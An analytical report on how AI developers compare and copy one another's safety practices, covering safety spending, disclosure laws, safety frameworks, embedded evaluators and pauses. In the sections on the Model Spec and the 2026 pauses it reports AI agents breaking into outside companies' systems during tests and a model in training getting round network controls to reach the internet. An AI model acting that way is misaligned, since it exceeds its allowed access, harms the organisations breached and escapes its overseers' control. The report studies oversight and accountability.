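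In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give Sutskever and Leike's new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team when the two men left in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

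The pledge was also based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later tripled, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, and its board apparently did not enforce it.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has since made separate plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. "AI resilience" is a core area of this investment, which is part of a $25 billion programme that also covers health. Some of the money will pay for safety research outside the company. It is debatable whether this spending belongs in a comparison of developers' safety spending, because it leaves OpenAI's own research budget unchanged.

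### How the definition changes the ranking

Even full disclosure would not settle which developer spends the most on safety. The share of a developer's research budget that goes to safety depends on what the developer counts as safety, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two developers. Suppose two developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. The first spends $0.2 billion on alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend), $0.6 billion on safeguards and security, and $0.7 billion on training models to behave acceptably.

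The second developer spends $0.4 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.2 billion on these activities. Their safety shares are then:

| What counts as safety spending | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 2% | 4% |
| Plus safeguards and security | 8% | 6% |
| Plus training for acceptable behaviour | 15% | 8% |

The second developer spends twice as much as the first under the narrowest definition of safety spending and about half as much under the widest. Either chief executive could therefore show the board a peer comparison in which their own company spends more.

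Safety spending can reasonably be defined narrowly or broadly. Training a model not to insult customers or help criminals prevents harm, but a developer would do much of it anyway to make the product sellable. Security protects the public if it stops a thief from misusing a model, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Alignment research is easier to separate from ordinary business, although some of it also makes models more useful. A narrow definition would therefore exclude most spending that pays for itself, but a developer that had sensibly put its money into security would get no credit for it.

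A board could apply one definition of safety spending to its own company every year to see whether the share spent on safety was rising, but it would need to see rivals' accounts to do the same for them.

### Which disclosures the law requires

Laws are beginning to provide some of the missing information on safety practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the AI Safety Index that the industry's voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

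California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers the models they use internally and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot tell a sensible revision from a quiet weakening of the framework, and this requirement helps with that problem.

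In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fine is unlikely to worry its board for financial reasons. Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company promises only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to prove that it broke that promise, so the law gives lawyers a reason to prefer the vague language that the raters mark down.

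New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a law too, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

In the European Union, duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that commits them to giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Regulators can therefore compare developers in more detail than the public or a rival's directors.

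The rules in California, New York and the EU should make it easier to compare developers' safety frameworks, tests and incidents. They do not require developers to publish what they spend on safety, so comparisons of spending will still depend on what companies choose to disclose.

Congress could change the position of the states. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

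- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities. It is the only one with support from both parties. Most of it would take effect after 18 months.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

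The White House's "SI Force", which oversees policy on superintelligence, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The audits would help boards compare developers only if all the auditors used the same definitions and the companies shared the results.

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden state disclosure rules. The podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that it would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. That would have undone most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite this part. Wiblin accepts that the company has reason to fear giving wide discretion to a federal government that has been hostile to it, but he argues that this is a reason to leave more power with the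 states. Anthropic had the highest grade for information sharing while it was lobbying for a law that could have reduced what states can make its rivals disclose.

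## Observed conduct: how AI developers respond to one another's safeguards

AI developers often refer to one another when they change their safety practices. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match a safeguard Anthropic had just announced. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development on its own, arguing that such a pause could backfire if less careful rivals carried on. Both companies also faced new laws, embarrassing incidents and public pressure, so rivals were not the only influence on either.

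### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before governments and companies met at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Stelling and colleagues later scored the frameworks of 12 companies, 10 of which had signed in Seoul. Z.ai, another signatory, has not published a framework.

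Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. Anthropic's framework had been available to copy since September 2023, so the timing suggests that the summit deadline mattered more than the example of earlier companies, though the later companies may have copied them too.

In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that two kinds of report it now prepares parallel Anthropic's, one on what a model can do and the other on how well the safeguards deal with it. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These borrowings changed how OpenAI documents risk, but they don't show that it tested longer or built stronger safeguards because of its rivals.

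On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values such as honesty and minimising harm. It was plausibly responding to Anthropic's example, to outside scrutiny, or to both. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the new version with the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. It also mentions the scrutiny OpenAI faced after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI concedes its current models do not fully live up to the new version.

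### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic argued that such comparisons help because no single team can think of every useful test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 model came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude.

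The exercise placed a fairly small burden on the two companies, since neither had to delay a model or show its rival an unreleased one. Any later safeguard at either company is hard to link to the results.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has since made broader comparisons possible. It asked several developers for access to their most capable internal models and for confidential information about how they monitored those models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public report, and the developers decided which confidential information it could publish. A board that saw its company's private report would learn far more than from any public rating, but it would not see what METR had told the company's rivals.

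### The promise of embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one developer matching another began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Recent incidents may explain why both men wanted outside evaluators, but they don't explain why both made the same promise on the same day.

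Altman's pledge extended something OpenAI was already trying. Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, worked inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Nine weeks later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

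- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
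- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also regard the arrangement as a retreat. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

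Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had agreed to weaker terms in the summer, which did not allow them to independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

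Anthropic's version has a different weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

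Anthropic sets a stricter standard for reviewers of its risk reports. Its current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing them. Accenture might not meet that standard if Anthropic applied it to embedded evaluators.

Both companies can therefore tell their boards that they host embedded evaluators, although OpenAI has restricted its evaluators' access and Anthropic has chosen one with a commercial tie. Directors who ask only whether their company has matched its rival would miss these problems.

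### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to AP, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

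The accord could make the companies' practices more alike without any company copying another, because the government asked all of them for the same things at once. OpenAI and Anthropic already had the kind of board committee the accord calls for, so that part requires little of them. Outside auditing requires more, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators.

That makes it difficult to say why OpenAI acted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the step to political pressure, and notes that California sued OpenAI the same week over 80 incidents that the state described as a loss of control. Altman's pledge, the accord and the lawsuit all gave OpenAI reason to act. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the pledge. This may be because its evaluators' access comes closer to meeting the accord's terms.

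Hiring auditors alone will not give boards a reliable comparison. Researchers told NPR that safety tests often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. The companies also have much more power than the evaluators, who depend on them for access, and no uniform rules govern the work.

### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its own safety requirements if another leading developer releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

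OpenAI reasons that once a rival has released such a system, its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger, because a criminal whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response only if it rigorously confirms the release, judges that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and publicly acknowledges the change. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support that claim.

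Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival would, on its own, let OpenAI drop to 61%. If other developers had the same rule, they could all drop to 61%, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

The condition on overall risk should prevent much of this, but it works less well when several developers apply it separately. If the rival's model creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and five other developers each add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards, the yearly risk rises to 1.5%. Yet each of the five could reasonably call its own contribution too small to matter.

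OpenAI also considers rivals when its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not attach the public acknowledgement or the other conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

Critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critic objects that the framework is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". If the required level of confidence is unclear, outsiders will struggle to notice when the company lowers it.

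OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of its April 2025 rule on rivals. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The revision may remove the rule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far.

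Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It says that if it paused while others carried on with weak protections, those developers "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that it also told the press the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

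Someone who had pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that the policy was a binding promise. A reader who replied to the post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

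In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot keep. The objection is strong because Anthropic's rivals can make its argument equally well. If each developer refuses to pause until the others do, none will pause, even if all would prefer a joint pause to a race.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments of two kinds. It expects to meet some of them whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Others depend on rivals:

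- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If all its competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay development and release until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

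None of these commitments requires a developer to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut safety work is probably greatest. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with similar models, and each independently has a 70% chance of having strong safety measures. There is only a 24% chance that all four have them, in which case Anthropic must match them.

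The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic reserves this term for models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" delaying models below that level, but has not promised to.

The third commitment is the most direct written evidence that benchmarking can raise a developer's safety practice. Because it never requires a delay, it is likely to spread mainly cheap improvements, like those at the mines and factories. It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever adopted a safeguard because of it.

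### Other developers and the choice of baseline

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned, in broader terms than OpenAI, that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some measures protect society only if every relevant company uses them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than a rival.

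Meta's framework from the same month made the comparison less explicitly. It reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model might not qualify if a rival's model already made the attack possible.

| Developer | What a rival does | How the developer may or must respond | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Must remain more protective than the rival |
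| Anthropic | Falls clearly behind, along with all others | Must delay until it has contained the risk | Only for "highly capable" models |
| Anthropic | Has strong safety measures, as do all others | Must match or exceed them, delaying if necessary | Only for "highly capable" models |
| Anthropic | Introduces a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Need not delay |
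| Google DeepMind | Does not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | None comparable to OpenAI's |
| Meta | Already makes the attack possible | May put its own model in a lower category | Depends on how Meta defines the existing risk |

Measuring each new model's danger only against the previous model can miss a large total increase. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it adds 10 points to an attacker's ability, and developers release three models in turn, each 4 points more helpful to an attacker than the last. The third model adds 12 points compared with having no model at all, but none of the three would count as dangerous if each were compared only with the one before it.

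OpenAI assesses biological and chemical weapons risk by comparing its models' help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as part of its baseline for new biological and chemical weapons. A rival's release therefore cannot make either company's model look less dangerous on these measures, although it can still affect which safeguards OpenAI thinks are worth having.

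### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The EU's code of practice lets a developer that has signed it skip some requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if the developer shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the EU published the code in July 2025, or its developer must have completed the code's full risk assessment. The company relying on the comparison must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. Its own model must score no more than negligibly higher on tests of the relevant capabilities, and the company must have no reason to expect its model to be more dangerous in other ways.

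This rule sets a minimum standard for safeguards, because a developer that removed one of the reference model's important safeguards could no longer claim that its model was similarly safe. Developers also cannot use the rule to justify a new model that is much more capable than its predecessors, so it mainly helps companies that are behind the leaders or making small updates.

The reference model is the weak point. A model already on the market in July 2025 did not have to go through the code's assessment first. If its developer overlooked a risk, everyone who relies on the comparison may repeat the mistake.

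Fewer outsiders will look for a shared flaw if only the reference model is evaluated. Suppose five models share a flaw and an outside evaluator has an 80% chance of finding it in any one of them. If five evaluators each check a different model independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.03%. If one evaluator checks only the reference model, the chance of missing it is 20%. If the reference model predates the code, perhaps nobody will check at all.

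Companies must know the reference model well, which makes it hard to use a rival's closed model, so most will probably use their own earlier models or ones anyone can download. The code also bars a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These limits make a weak standard less likely to spread between companies, but a developer could still carry its own early mistake forward.

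The code's security rules are more likely to spread weak security between companies. A developer does not have to meet them for a model if a more capable one is already available to download. This exemption makes sense for the individual model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But when one company releases a powerful model for download, its rivals no longer have to meet the rules for any weaker model.

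### The pauses of summer 2026

Developers paused work several times in the summer of 2026. If they were responding to incidents, each pause should have followed a problem at the company that paused, whereas if they were imitating one another, a company should sometimes have paused soon after a rival did, without a problem of its own.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What the developer paused |
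|---|---|---|
| After mid-July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or use the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI was still dealing with both problems | OpenAI had paused two weeks of training for release and was holding back its largest planned training run |
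| Announced 31 August | Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks |
| 20 September | A model in training got round OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |

These pauses look much more like responses to incidents than imitation of other developers. OpenAI made most of them, each after a problem with its own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* connects the August measures to both the break-in and the tests of Astra. OpenAI also had its own rule to follow, since its framework called for it to halt development of a model at the highest danger level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

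Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, so imitation may have contributed to its decision. But Anthropic had its own security failures to fix, and the table would look the same if Anthropic had ignored OpenAI's pause.

Information may have spread between AI developers even if the decision to pause did not. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One company's admission gives others a reason to check their own records and makes it less embarrassing to report what they find. Similarly, workplaces in Johnson's study became safer after a press release about a neighbour.

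OpenAI's executives mentioned the rest of the industry but did not present it as a standard to match. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said training would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of preparing for the same kind of development at other companies.

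Some of the new safeguards use extra computing power for as long as they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If every task needs 20% more computing power, the same chips do about a sixth less work. A rival that skips the monitoring doesn't lose this capacity, and it keeps that advantage for as long as it avoids an incident.

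ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September stop lasted 11 days. That stop probably cost less. If OpenAI's revenue were doubling every year and the stop delayed all its growth by 11 days, revenue would be about 2% below plan. The effect could be larger if customers moved to a rival during the stop.

### Slowing down together

Developers are much less willing to slow down in general than to stop and fix a particular problem. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will host embedded evaluators without waiting for others, but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November could therefore expect it to delay a particular model over security concerns, as it already had, but not to give up its competitive position.

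OpenAI took a similar position in a 30 November essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. It argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground. It also said that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

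If that is accurate, OpenAI did not need a comparison with its peers to decide to pause. But the company has an interest in saying so, because the claim makes it look responsible and supports rules that would bind its competitors. It also promised it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future, and urged every leading developer to promise the same. Nobody can test that promise until keeping it requires a major sacrifice.

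### Boards, investors and raters as causes

Boards have approved changes in safety practice, but the public record rarely shows that they initiated them. One exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which finished a 90-day review in September 2024 and recommended stronger security, more transparency and closer work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it would adopt the recommendations. The committee did not present them as a way to catch up with a rival.

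At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the safety framework propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the company followed this rule in February 2026, its directors approved dropping the promise to pause, and so supported a chief executive who wanted to promise less because of competitors. There is no sign that they pushed him to do it.

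No investor appears to have publicly claimed or received credit for any of the changes described here. Raters have a slightly better record, since developers disclosed new information while researchers were preparing the 2024 transparency scores, but disclosure is only a small part of safety practice. The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to restore its stronger commitment to pausing, but Anthropic has apparently not done so.

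This silence is weak evidence that boards and investors have no influence, because they usually apply pressure in private. Suppose one in five changes in safety practice results from such pressure, and outsiders learn of the pressure in one in five of those cases. The chance that none of ten changes would be publicly linked to a board or an investor is then 66%.

The influence of governments and critics on a developer's safeguards is easier to identify than that of other developers. OpenAI named the White House accord as a reason for its outside assessments. Anthropic changed the wording of its policy in April 2026 after readers pointed out unclear passages, according to its record of updates. One revision made explicit that the company may pause even when its commitments about competitors do not require it to.
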